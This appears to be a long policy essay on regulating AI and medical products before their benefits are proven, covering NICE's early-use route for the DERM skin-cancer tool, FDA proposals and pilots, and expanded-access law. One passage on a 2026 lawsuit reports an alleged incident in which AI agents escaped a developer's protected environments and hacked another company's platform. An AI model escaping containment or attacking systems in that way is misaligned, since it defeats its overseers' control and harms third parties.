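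A defender of the regulator can answer that stopping a company from injuring people is a form of protection, as when the police stop a reckless driver. The 38 may have no right to a rescue that injures somebody else. This answer is strong when a self-driving car endangers pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with it, but much weaker when the people at risk choose to use the product. An ill person who opens the symptom checker has a 38% chance of being helped and an 8% chance of being harmed, and most people who understood those odds would accept them.

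Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2005), writing about capital punishment, argue that the distinction between acts and omissions means little for governments, which are always choosing between policies. Their view is controversial, but a regulator can reject parts of it and still recognize that refusing a product is also an act.

### Public trust

A bad release can also make people reject good products. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, made this argument in a newspaper article about Utah's trial of AI that prescribes without a doctor, which the state's medical board has also objected to. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes him as writing that trust "is not a feature. It is the foundation". Whyte wants rigorous evaluation before doctors start to use such systems.

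Vaccines provide some alarming evidence for this. In 2016, the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine, and more than 800,000 received it. In November 2017, its maker, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in children who had not had the disease before vaccination. Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. The question was about vaccines in general, so the loss of confidence extended to vaccines that had nothing to do with dengue. Politicians made the scandal worse, and the fall may not be entirely due to Dengvaxia.

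But Dengvaxia had passed trials with more than 30,000 children, and those trials had already shown signs of a possible danger to the youngest. A formal standard does little for trust if officials overlook such signs.

Trust can also recover. In 1955, the American company Cutter Laboratories sold batches of polio vaccine containing live virus, which killed ten people and paralysed more than 150. The government suspended vaccination, tightened its checks and resumed within weeks. American polio cases fell from about 29,000 that year to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. Parents had good reason to fear polio, and the authorities had found the fault and corrected it in public. The case for withholding on grounds of trust is therefore weaker where people badly want the product and a regulator can quickly trace what went wrong, though tracing the fault would be hard for many AI systems.

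### Proof or a ban

Someone who demands proof can say what evidence would change their mind, as the AMA does when it asks for auditable data. Four American nonprofits have asked for something closer to a ban. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to forbid the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from independently directing research into more capable ones.

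The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have no reliable method of controlling their AI systems. It cites a July incident in which hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from OpenAI's protected environments and hacked another company's platform. It also cites company leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling in the case as of 13 November.

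Two other legal challenges would let OpenAI develop new models only under certain conditions. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

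The nonprofits' proposed limit is blunt. As EconoTimes describes it, the order would forbid a more capable new model even if it were also easier to control, while leaving in use the models that the plaintiffs blame for this year's attacks. It would also bind only five American developers, and the Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation partly because it fears falling behind China.

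The plaintiffs could reply that ordinary product testing is no use here. It relies on learning from failures, such as deaths in a drug trial, and nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone. If they are also right that no reliable method of control exists, no company can currently meet the eight states' demand for proof, which would work as a ban until somebody finds such a method.

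## The case for limited use while evidence is gathered

Some of the evidence a cautious regulator wants can only come from use. A company can test a skin-cancer program on stored photographs, but it won't know how much time the program saves doctors until they work with it. People who favour limited use would release a promising system to some patients or for a set period, study what happens, and then decide whether to keep it.

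### What it is worth to learn more

Medical researchers usually ask whether the difference between two treatments is statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. In *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton argued that this is the wrong test for choosing between them. If the new treatment has the higher expected benefit after costs, a health service that keeps the old one because the difference isn't significant gives its patients the option with the worse expected result. Whether to collect more evidence is a separate question, which depends on whether the expected gain from learning more before deciding (the *value of information*) outweighs the expense and delay. That gain is zero if the evidence could not change the decision.

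Suppose a health service could use an AI triage tool for ten years before something better replaces it. There is a 60% chance that the tool gains patients 100 QALYs a year after running costs and a 40% chance that it loses them 50, so the expected gain is 40 a year. A two-year study would show for certain which is true, and would cost the equivalent of 20 QALYs. The table gives the expected gain over ten years for a tool that costs nothing to install and for one with an unrecoverable installation cost equivalent to 300 QALYs.

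| Choice | Free to install | Installation costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Use now, with no study | 400 | 100 |
| Study first, then use the tool if it is good | 460 | 280 |
| Use now and study, then drop the tool if it is bad | 540 | 240 |

If the tool is free to install, the best choice is to use it while studying it. There is a 40% chance that the tool is bad, and in that case the study would spare patients eight more years of its use. Avoiding that risk is worth 160 QALYs, compared with the 20 QALYs given up to run the study. Using the tool during the two years of study also adds an average of 40 QALYs a year.

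Waiting becomes the better choice once the installation cost is included. A service that waits pays the 300 only if the tool proves good, so its expected installation cost falls to 180. The saving of 120 exceeds the 80 lost by waiting. Such costs are common with software. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, list staff training and connections to existing computer systems, and add that removing a product can also cost money.

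Early use can also make the study impossible. A randomized trial needs some patients to go without the tool, and few will volunteer for that once everyone can have it. The third choice is then unavailable, and studying first (460) is better than using the tool now (400), even if installation is free.

Claxton and colleagues (2012), advising NICE, used this reasoning to set out four decisions a health service can make about a product. It can approve the product or reject it. It can also approve it "only with research", which makes it available to any suitable patient while a study runs, or "only in research", which limits it to patients in the study. A product that looks worthwhile on present evidence may still be better limited to the study if its costs are irreversible or if general use would prevent the research.

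Two assumptions in the example favour early use. The first is that the service will drop the tool if it proves bad; if it won't, the study is worthless. The second is that patients get the benefit of the first two years, even though the company has a strong incentive to charge as much as the buyer will pay. If the price absorbed the whole average gain of 40 a year, patients would gain nothing on average from early use while the study ran, and any installation cost would make waiting the better choice.

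### NICE's early-use procedure

NICE began making early-use recommendations in 2022, under the name "early value assessment". An *early-use recommendation* lets England's National Health Service (NHS) use a product for a limited time while the maker collects set evidence. An assessment takes about six months. Outside academics get nine weeks to review the evidence and, normally, to build a simple economic model. A committee then works through four questions, which NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* sets out:

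1. Could the product plausibly meet a need that present care leaves unmet? If it will not, the NHS should not use it. If the answer is too uncertain, the committee asks for more research.
2. Could it plausibly offer value for money against the relevant comparator? A poor or very uncertain answer has the same consequences.
3. Can the NHS manage the clinical, organisational and financial risks, for example by restricting how staff use the product, monitoring its safety or changing how the company charges? If not, the product does not qualify for early use.
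4. Should the NHS use it while the company gathers evidence? The committee should be more confident of value for money where costs are irreversible. It should also consider whether studies already under way will settle the matter anyway, and what a recommendation would do to them.

The fourth question therefore covers both of Claxton's complications, but the committee has to weigh them by judgement. NICE does not require a value-of-information analysis, and Lovell and colleagues, who carry out assessments for NICE, say that assessors often lack the time or expertise to do one.

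The committee can reach three verdicts. It can recommend use while further evidence is generated, which lets hospitals pay for the product from core NHS funds. It can decide that more research is needed, in which case patients can get the product only if company, research or other non-core money covers it. This verdict is close to Claxton's "only in research". Or it can decide that the NHS should not use the product.

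An early-use recommendation comes with a list of uncertainties for the company to resolve, normally within three years. The company must show after six months that it has arranged the studies, then report every year. NICE can withdraw the recommendation if the company doesn't comply. At the end of the period, NICE reviews the evidence and decides whether to recommend routine use.

Wong and McArthur, in *Learning While Using*, counted 12 NICE assessments between June 2025 and June 2026, covering 89 technologies. NICE recommended 41 of the technologies for use with evidence generation and turned down or deferred the other 48. Eleven of the 12 assessments recommended at least one technology. The exception, an assessment of AI that helps to read heart ultrasound scans for signs of heart failure, produced no positive recommendation. Wong and McArthur work for a consultancy, a single reviewer did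 the counting, and the total includes updates of earlier guidance.

Harmala, Unwin and colleagues at NICE found in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* that 28 of the 33 evaluations of digital products since 2010 used the early-use route. In 15 cases, nobody had compared the product with standard care or followed patients for long enough, so the essential evidence still missing included data on effectiveness, which is a large gap to leave while the NHS pays for the product.

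### One product's route through the procedure

Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), made by Skin Analytics, analyses photographs of skin lesions to sort possible cancers from harmless growths. British dermatology departments receive about 720,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer a year, and only 6% are cancer. A 2021 review found 659 consultant dermatologists in England's NHS and 159 full-time vacancies. If DERM could clear many of the harmless lesions, dermatologists would have more time for other patients.

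NICE's committee first decided against early use of DERM, calling in a 2024 draft for more research before the NHS adopted it. In hospitals already using it, DERM caught 95% of melanomas, an especially dangerous skin cancer, so the committee noted that it might wrongly discharge 1 in 20 people who had one. A second look by a doctor would catch some of those cases but might use up the time that DERM was meant to save. At two NHS trusts, the reviewing doctors overturned 40 to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges. DERM missed few or none of the cancers there, so most of those reversals must have kept people without cancer in the urgent queue.

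The figure of 1 in 20 also needs a comparison, because dermatologists miss cancers too. NICE relied mainly on two studies. One compared DERM with teledermatology, in which a specialist judges photographs remotely, and the other with a dermatologist who saw the patient in person.

| | Cancers detected | Non-cancers correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Teledermatology | 97.0% | 71.9% |
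| | | |
| DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| Dermatologist in person | 93.8% | 77.4% |

The committee found nothing to suggest that DERM was worse at finding cancer. But neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent, and the margins of error were wide. In the comparison with teledermatology, DERM's true detection rate could plausibly have been from 85% to 98%.

After formal challenges to NICE's decision, a review panel found that the committee had not followed the early-use framework. The committee had accepted that DERM could plausibly help, because it might halve referrals to dermatologists within the urgent pathway, and that hospitals had ways to manage the risks. Under NICE's rules, those findings led to a recommendation for use. In May 2025, the final guidance, now numbered HTG746, allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years. The accuracy figures had hardly changed between the draft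 and the final version, so the outcome depended on how much proof the committee could demand under the rules.

As conditions of use, NICE requires staff to monitor DERM's accuracy. It also requires a health professional to review DERM's assessments of people with black or brown skin, because most of the evidence comes from people with white skin. This review protects those patients and lets researchers gather the missing data by comparing the professional's judgement with DERM's output.

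The company must now show how DERM affects hospitals' workload and how accurate it is on darker skin. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2025) suggests non-randomised comparisons, either between hospitals that use DERM and similar ones that don't, or within the same hospital before and after it starts using DERM.

In March 2026, NICE moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology's from "essential" to supporting evidence, and the plan describes the existing data as "good indirect evidence". This is hard to reconcile with the theory. DERM can assess about three-quarters of urgent lesions. If it read all of those, and cancer were as common among them as among the rest, each percentage point of detection would represent about 320 cancers a year. The three-point gap between DERM and teledermatology may well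 be due to chance, but if it is real, DERM would miss nearly 1,000 more cancers a year than specialists reading the same photographs. A study that could rule this out would be very valuable.

The comparison may also get harder. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports that 25 NHS organisations already use the product, and quotes a government plan for AI triage to become standard in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, "subject to NICE approval". DERM's three years end in May 2028. If hospitals adopt it quickly, few will be left as a comparison group, and NICE will have to rely on before-and-after studies, in which anything else that changed at the hospital can distort the result.

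### The FDA's discussion paper

A product must have approval from a safety regulator before a hospital can use it through NICE's early-use route. The United States is considering whether to accept uncertainty earlier, before the FDA has authorised a device for sale.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI sorts a device's functions on a two-axis grid. The first axis is how far the function acts for the user. It may give information (such as a heart-disease risk score), direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the agency's examples, some of which appear here.

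| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the user | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A company could not lower a function's risk ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. A function might count as riskier when it is meant for patients rather than doctors, because patients are less able to spot an error. Sending everybody to the emergency department would also count as a harm.

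The higher the risk, the more evidence the FDA might want. A company would first run its device through a large set of test cases that cover matters such as recognising emergencies, staying within its intended use and calculating doses. It would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways, listed here from least to most rigorous:

1. Run the device on information from past patients.
2. Run it in the background on current patients, and hide its output from the people treating them.
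3. Have trained actors consult it as patients.
4. Have clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Follow patients in a prospective study, sometimes with random assignment.

The first three expose no patient to the device's mistakes, so they provide evidence before anyone has to accept a risk. Not every device would need the fifth. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

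The agency also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale. Companies would then need less evidence before selling a device (*premarket evidence*) and would gather more while people use it (*postmarket evidence*). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, has campaigned for this since 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software on one group of people, months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody foresaw. It adds that the cost of premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything.

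The argument is good for software that changes often. But the agency suggests monitoring devices by repeating the original tests, having clinicians check a sample of outputs, and watching for changes in performance over time. These methods can detect a device that is getting worse or giving bad advice, but none includes a comparison group, so they cannot show whether patients are better off than they would have been without the device. A device with weak premarket evidence of benefit could therefore pass all three checks for years.

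None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington thinks formal rules could be months or years away.

### The TEMPO pilot

On a small scale, the FDA is already making the trade. Its TEMPO pilot, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, relies on *enforcement discretion*, a regulator's stated choice not to enforce a requirement against a given product for now. Selected companies can offer a device for a use that the agency has not authorised. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* gives the main conditions:

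- The maker must be based in the United States.
- The device must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises, which rules out anything like Utah's trial of prescribing without a doctor.
- It must treat certain chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain or depression, and must not pose a potential for serious risk.
- The maker may offer it only for care under ACCESS, a new payment scheme in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans.
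- The maker must collect and report data on how patients do, and the agency expects it to use those data to apply for full authorisation.

The FDA plans to accept up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas into its digital device pilot. Dexcom was the first, in July 2026, and *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) lists three more as of 21 August.

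| Company | Device | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Combines live glucose readings with AI analysis to help detect and control diabetes |
| Cadence Solutions | HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians adjust drugs for stage 2 high blood pressure |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent for significant depression or anxiety |
| SonderMind | A smartphone app | Supports adults with moderate depression or anxiety alongside therapy or medication |

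Limbic's product is the hardest to reconcile with the condition about serious risk. Its agent conducts 20-minute, clinician-supervised therapy sessions by telephone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare*. Some people with significant depression are suicidal, and a voice agent that missed the signs could do severe harm. The FDA evidently thinks the clinicians reduce this danger enough for a pilot. MedTech Dive reports that patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

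### Whether the evidence arrives

A company that is already selling its product has less reason to finish a study, particularly one that might go badly. In the earlier example, early use with a study was worth 540 QALYs, early use without one 400, and waiting for the study 460. If the company would always finish the study when kept off the market, early use is better only if the chance of it finishing while selling is above about 43%.

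Drugs and devices have a poor record of evidence being gathered while they are in use. Between 2010 and 2016, England's Cancer Drugs Fund spent more than £1 billion on drugs that the NHS did not routinely provide, and the health service never collected enough data to tell whether patients had benefited. NICE and the NHS relaunched the fund in 2016 with a data agreement for each drug. Lovell and colleagues still cite widespread non-compliance with agreements of this kind, and studies that failed to address the main uncertainty. In the United States, Rathi and colleagues (2015) examined high-risk devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011, and found that only about 13% of the studies begun after approval were complete three to five years later. Some of the longer studies may have finished since, but NICE allows only three years.

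Early-use guidance is too new to judge by its results. When Lovell and colleagues published in October 2025, no product had completed its evidence period, and they expected the first reassessments in 2026. They worried that the agreements contained no quality standards and that a company faced no clear penalty for poor data beyond a greater risk of rejection later. Money is also short, since a single round of public funding had supported only seven research projects. Skin Analytics says it aims to comply with its plan, but that hospitals using DERM need not take part in the extra studies. NICE permits DERM's use only while the evidence is being generated, so a hospital that contributes nothing depends on others to generate the evidence that permission requires.

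Early use also changes who bears the loss if a product fails. The company carries the financial risk while the NHS waits for evidence, but Lovell and colleagues point out that when the NHS buys early, other patients lose the care that the same money would have bought. They add that patients can lose as much in total from a cheap, low-risk product with very many users as from a risky drug with few.

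### Who sets the limits, and who consents

Companies in TEMPO propose their own performance goals, plans for reducing risks to patients and schedules for reporting harm. The FDA evaluates these proposals when it chooses participants, but has published no common minimum. There is a reasonable case for some of this, because an app for depression and a tool for adjusting blood-pressure drugs need different targets, and the maker knows its product best. But the maker also has the most to gain from an easy target. The first company joined only in July 2026, so nobody yet knows how demanding the goals are or whether a company will miss them.

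Independent checks would help. The discussion paper proposes that companies set their pass marks before testing, and that the people who grade the answers be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. In England, NICE decides which questions Skin Analytics must answer, and NHS England has set up an independent group to oversee the data, although the company still organises and analyses the studies.

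Patients may not realise that they are helping to test a product. In TEMPO, the FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including those on informed consent and ethics board review. The FDA's July announcement, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), mentions premarket authorisation and the rules for investigational devices as examples, but does not make clear whether any company has been excused from obtaining consent. In England, patients must agree before a hospital uses AI to assess their skin, and NICE advises that they should understand that their data will help to fill gaps in the evidence. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face appointment and were uneasy about early use without a professional's review. Most of the 21 patients interviewed in one evaluation of DERM were happy with the service, largely because it was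 quick, but their satisfaction does not show whether they knew it was still being tested.

Strict consent rules can discourage research without protecting anyone. The paediatrician Richard Smithells complained in 1975 that he needed permission to try a new drug on half of his patients, but none to prescribe it to all of them. Waiving the formal rules for a low-risk study is therefore defensible, but patients should still be told they are in one. Limbic's agent could tell them at the start of the first call that the FDA has not authorised it and that their results will help the FDA decide whether to do so.

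## The case for access when people have no alternative

A patient may reasonably accept an unproven treatment when every proven one has failed. *Expanded access* legally allows seriously ill patients with no comparable alternative to use an unapproved drug or device outside a trial. The same reasoning would let a person who cannot get a therapist or a lawyer use a chatbot that is too flawed to offer to people with better options.

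### AIDS and the first access rules

According to Polak (2023), before the 1980s the FDA let doctors prescribe experimental drugs to severely ill patients only informally, case by case. AIDS greatly strained this arrangement because thousands of people were dying of the disease and no approved treatment existed. In September 1986, researchers stopped a trial of the drug AZT after 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. AZT's maker then supplied the drug to more than 4,000 patients before the FDA approved it in March 1987.

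Two months later, the FDA wrote the practice into its rules. According to the FDA's later summary, the rules allowed wide use of an unapproved drug for a serious disease if patients had no satisfactory alternative, trials were under way or complete, and the maker was actively seeking approval. The protest group ACT UP wanted much more. In October 1988, more than 1,000 demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand earlier access, and police arrested about 180 of them. The next year, Bristol-Myers began giving its drug ddI free to patients for whom AZT had failed, while trials of ddI were still recruiting. More than 20,000 people eventually got ddI that way.

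Some activists later had second thoughts about speeding up access. In 1994, the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA to insist on a larger trial of saquinavir, a new AIDS drug. Its members had found that early access left patients choosing between drugs that nobody had tested properly.

### Need and autonomy

Suppose a drug cures 20 in 100 patients and quickly kills 10. If all 100 would otherwise die within a year, the drug saves 20 lives, and 10 patients die some months earlier than they would have. But if an established treatment would have cured 60 of them, 40 fewer patients are cured by switching to the drug. The argument from need is therefore the argument for deploying a system that improves on the status quo, applied to people whose status quo is very bad.

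The argument from autonomy is that competent adults may take risks with their own lives, as mountaineers do, so patients may try a drug even when the odds are against them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, the Goldwater Institute, which led the campaign for "right to try" laws, mainly wanted to remove the government from the patient's choice. But this argument applies equally to patients who have good alternatives, so it cannot explain why access laws exclude them. American courts have also not accepted that patients have a constitutional right to such drugs. Shipman & Goodwin's *Federal Right to Try Act Becomes Law* quotes a 2007 appeals court ruling that terminally ill people have no "fundamental right to experimental drugs" that have passed only initial testing.

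A treatment is also no more likely to work because a patient has no good alternative. The bone marrow transplant that Zeckhauser's wife chose for advanced breast cancer was a procedure, so it needed no FDA approval. Rettig and colleagues report in *False Hope* (2007) that more than 30,000 American women had one. In a randomized trial published in 2000, 32% of the women who had transplants were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those on conventional chemotherapy. That difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the 10% gain that the doctors treating Zeckhauser's wife had guessed. Recruiting patients took most of the 1990s, partly because women could get the transplant without joining the trial.

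### How the law words "better than nothing"

The table compares five American routes and one in Europe. The drug rules come from the eCFR, the U.S. government's online edition of federal regulations. Devices have several routes of their own, described in the University of Nevada, Reno's *Emergency, Compassionate, Treatment, and Continued Uses of Investigational Devices* (2024). The last two rows cover the U.S. Congress's *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) and *Article 46* of the EU AI Act. An ethics board is a committee that protects people in medical research, and a phase 1 trial is a small, early study that mainly tests safety.

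| Route | Need | Evidence | Consent | Review | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access, drugs | Serious or immediately life-threatening disease, with "no comparable or satisfactory alternative therapy" | Potential benefit justifies the risks; larger groups need stronger evidence | Patient | FDA and ethics board | The treatment finishes or the FDA halts it |
| Expanded access, devices | Much the same as for drugs | For one patient, a risk no greater than the disease's; for wide use, evidence that the device works or may work | Patient | FDA and ethics board, except in emergencies | The treatment finishes or the FDA withdraws permission |
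| Humanitarian device exemption | A condition affecting at most 8,000 Americans a year, with no comparable device on sale | "Probable benefit" outweighs the risk; no proof of effectiveness | No special federal rule for ordinary treatment | FDA, then an ethics board or similar local committee | The FDA withdraws the exemption |
| Emergency use authorization | A declared emergency, with no "adequate, approved, and available alternative" | The product "may be effective", and its benefits outweigh its risks | Recipients may refuse; no signed form | FDA | The emergency declaration ends or the FDA revokes the authorization |
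| Right to Try | Life-threatening disease; the patient has exhausted approved options and cannot join a trial | A completed phase 1 trial and continuing development | Patient, in writing | A doctor certifies the need; no FDA or ethics board | The drug wins approval, its maker drops it or the FDA halts its trials |
| Article 46 | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life and health | The system already meets the Act's requirements | Nobody | A national authority; other member states and the European Commission may object | The normal assessment finishes or the Commission finds the permission unjustified |

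The evidence the FDA requires before patients can take an unapproved drug depends on how many will take it. A doctor who wants the drug for one patient must judge that it is probably no riskier than the disease. For a medium-sized group, the FDA must also see enough safety data to justify a trial of about that size, and at least preliminary evidence that the drug works or a plausible reason why it would. Widespread use for a serious disease ordinarily requires data from phase 3 trials, the large ones that precede approval. If the disease will probably kill patients within months, earlier data may be enough. However many patients there are, the FDA must find that access will not interfere with the trials needed for approval.

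Article 46 helps people without alternatives much less. It lets a country use a high-risk AI system before the official check that it complies with the Act, but the authority must still conclude that it does, so a system that is merely better than nothing would not qualify. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that July's amendments did not change the article's wording. They did postpone the duties that the article relaxes, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems (National Law Review) and to August 2028 for those built into products (Leaseurope). Medical devices and some other regulated products will be covered only by the exemptions in their own laws.

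Right to Try is at the other extreme. It removes the need for FDA and ethics board review, and it protects manufacturers from lawsuits over supplying a drug under the Act or refusing to supply one. Doctors are also protected from lawsuits over drugs supplied under the Act, unless they commit serious misconduct, such as gross negligence. When deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA generally may not count a patient's bad outcome against it unless the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. The law still keeps the rules against promoting an unapproved drug as safe or effective and against charging patients more than the drug's direct costs.

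### The record of access programmes

Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, the FDA allowed 99% of applications to treat a single patient with an unapproved drug (17,806 of 17,964), according to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. The share is still 99% without 2020, when emergency requests surged. The agency was somewhat stricter about groups, allowing 89% of 350 requests. It also approved 99% of the nearly 3,000 device requests it evaluated.

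These rates are a poor guide to a patient's chance of getting a drug, because companies can refuse first. The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026) confirms that the agency cannot compel them to supply one. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org for *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) that companies are far more likely than the agency to say no. Some manufacturers told the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that they feared a bad reaction in one patient could halt their drug's development. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reports only two such halts in almost 11,000 requests.

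The Right to Try law was supposed to make it easier for patients to get unapproved drugs. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. Companies must tell the FDA how many patients they treat, but the agency publishes only the number of drugs. The White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for President Trump's claim that the law has saved thousands of lives. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try.

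Congress had taken the regulator and the ethics board out of the process and removed most of the legal risk, but few companies responded. This is good evidence that the FDA's review was not the main obstacle. Alison Bateman-House, who studies access to unapproved drugs at New York University, points out that a company seeking the FDA's approval has no reason to avoid the agency. Jeffrey Singer of the libertarian Cato Institute, who supported the law, now thinks it failed, though he credits it with making expanded access better known and prompting the FDA to simplify its form. A doctor can now complete the form in about 45 minutes.

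Many patients who get a drug early are taking one that will never be approved. RAPS reports that about 30% of the drugs doctors requested later won approval. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* found a share of 76% among 210 drugs in publicly registered programmes. Companies often open these programmes around the time they apply for approval, which probably explains much of the gap. The results don't always reach later patients, either. The NHS's *Public availability of results of ClinicalTrials.gov‐registered expanded access studies* found public results for only 45% of 152 completed studies after a median of about four years.

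Whether access slows trials is harder to establish. The largest test came in 2020, when American hospitals gave Covid-19 patients convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who had recovered. Organisers planned an expanded access programme for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717. *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the 2,239 participating sites could have run trials instead. Nearly half had started a randomized drug trial in the two years before the pandemic, but only 78 started a randomized trial of plasma before its emergency authorization that August. About 44% had started no trial of any kind in those two years, so the programme probably reached patients who could not have joined one.

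Britain's RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% of each group died within 28 days. The American programme treated nine times as many people but had no control group, so it could not show whether plasma worked.

Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023) argue in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality* that authorization encouraged research. Joyner led the access programme. They count 18 randomized trials of plasma after the authorization and two before it. The count is weak evidence, because the later period was longer and trials take months to set up. Some of the trials also took place in countries where the American authorization did not apply. *Convalescent Plasma Treatment in Patients with Covid-19*, a review of 16 trials, includes one that stopped early after the authorization. Access probably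 slows a trial when patients can get the same treatment at the same hospital without risking a placebo.

### AI under emergency authorization

During the pandemic, the FDA also authorized AI devices on weaker evidence than usual. In 2020, it authorized CLEWICU, software that predicts which intensive-care patients with Covid-19 will develop respiratory failure or dangerously unstable circulation. Hospital staff still made the decisions, and the FDA cleared a version of the software through its ordinary process in early 2021.

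In March 2021, the FDA authorized an armband from Tiger Tech that used machine learning to screen people without symptoms. In a study of 467 people, it flagged 68 of the 69 who were infected and cleared 94.5% of the rest. If one in 100 people at a school entrance were infected, about five in six of its alarms would be false. That would make the armband a poor basis for diagnosis, but it may have been tolerable for screening. The FDA intended the armband to be used after a temperature check, which misses most people without symptoms, and anyone it flagged could then get a proper test.

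### Chatbots for people without a therapist or lawyer

Many people need help with mental illness or legal trouble and can't get it. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Some therapy chatbots have done better than a waiting list in randomized trials. But expanded access to unapproved drugs depends on four conditions, and a chatbot that anyone can open usually meets none of them: the need is diagnosed, a professional controls access, the number of users is small, and harm is confined to the person who consents.

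Without a check on need, the chatbot will also attract people who have an alternative. Suppose again that it provides 30% of a therapist's benefit. If more than 30 in every 100 users give up a therapist for it, users are worse off on average, even though it helps everyone who had no alternative. A mental-health service could prevent some of this switching by offering the chatbot to patients on its waiting list and letting them keep their place. Legal need is often easier to verify. A tenant facing eviction has a court summons, and the court's records show whether a lawyer is acting for them. Legal-aid offices give no help with about half the problems people bring them, and they could offer a chatbot to the people they turn away.

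A gatekeeper is harder to supply because these users lack access to professionals, but the gatekeeper need not provide the service. A worker with 1,500 hours a year could spend 15 minutes each with 6,000 people, checking for suicidal thoughts or an imminent court deadline, but could give only 150 people a ten-hour course of therapy. Someone would also have to follow up with users, just as a doctor who requests a drug through expanded access must also report harmful reactions. In places with no clinic or legal-aid office, requiring a professional gatekeeper would exclude the people with the strongest claim to access. Trained lay workers, like those on Zimbabwe's Friendship Bench, could do much of the screening there.

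The number of users matters because even a rare harm can affect many people if enough of them use a system. Outside 2020, the FDA received about 2,200 single-patient drug applications a year. A harm that struck one patient in 10,000 would occur among them about once every four or five years, but it would strike 1,000 of a chatbot's ten million users. When the FDA receives many similar requests, it may ask the company to consolidate them into a group programme, which requires more evidence. A regulator could similarly cap the number of accounts for a therapy chatbot and raise the cap as results came in. It would have to enforce the cap, because the plasma programme grew well beyond the 5,000 patients it was planned for.

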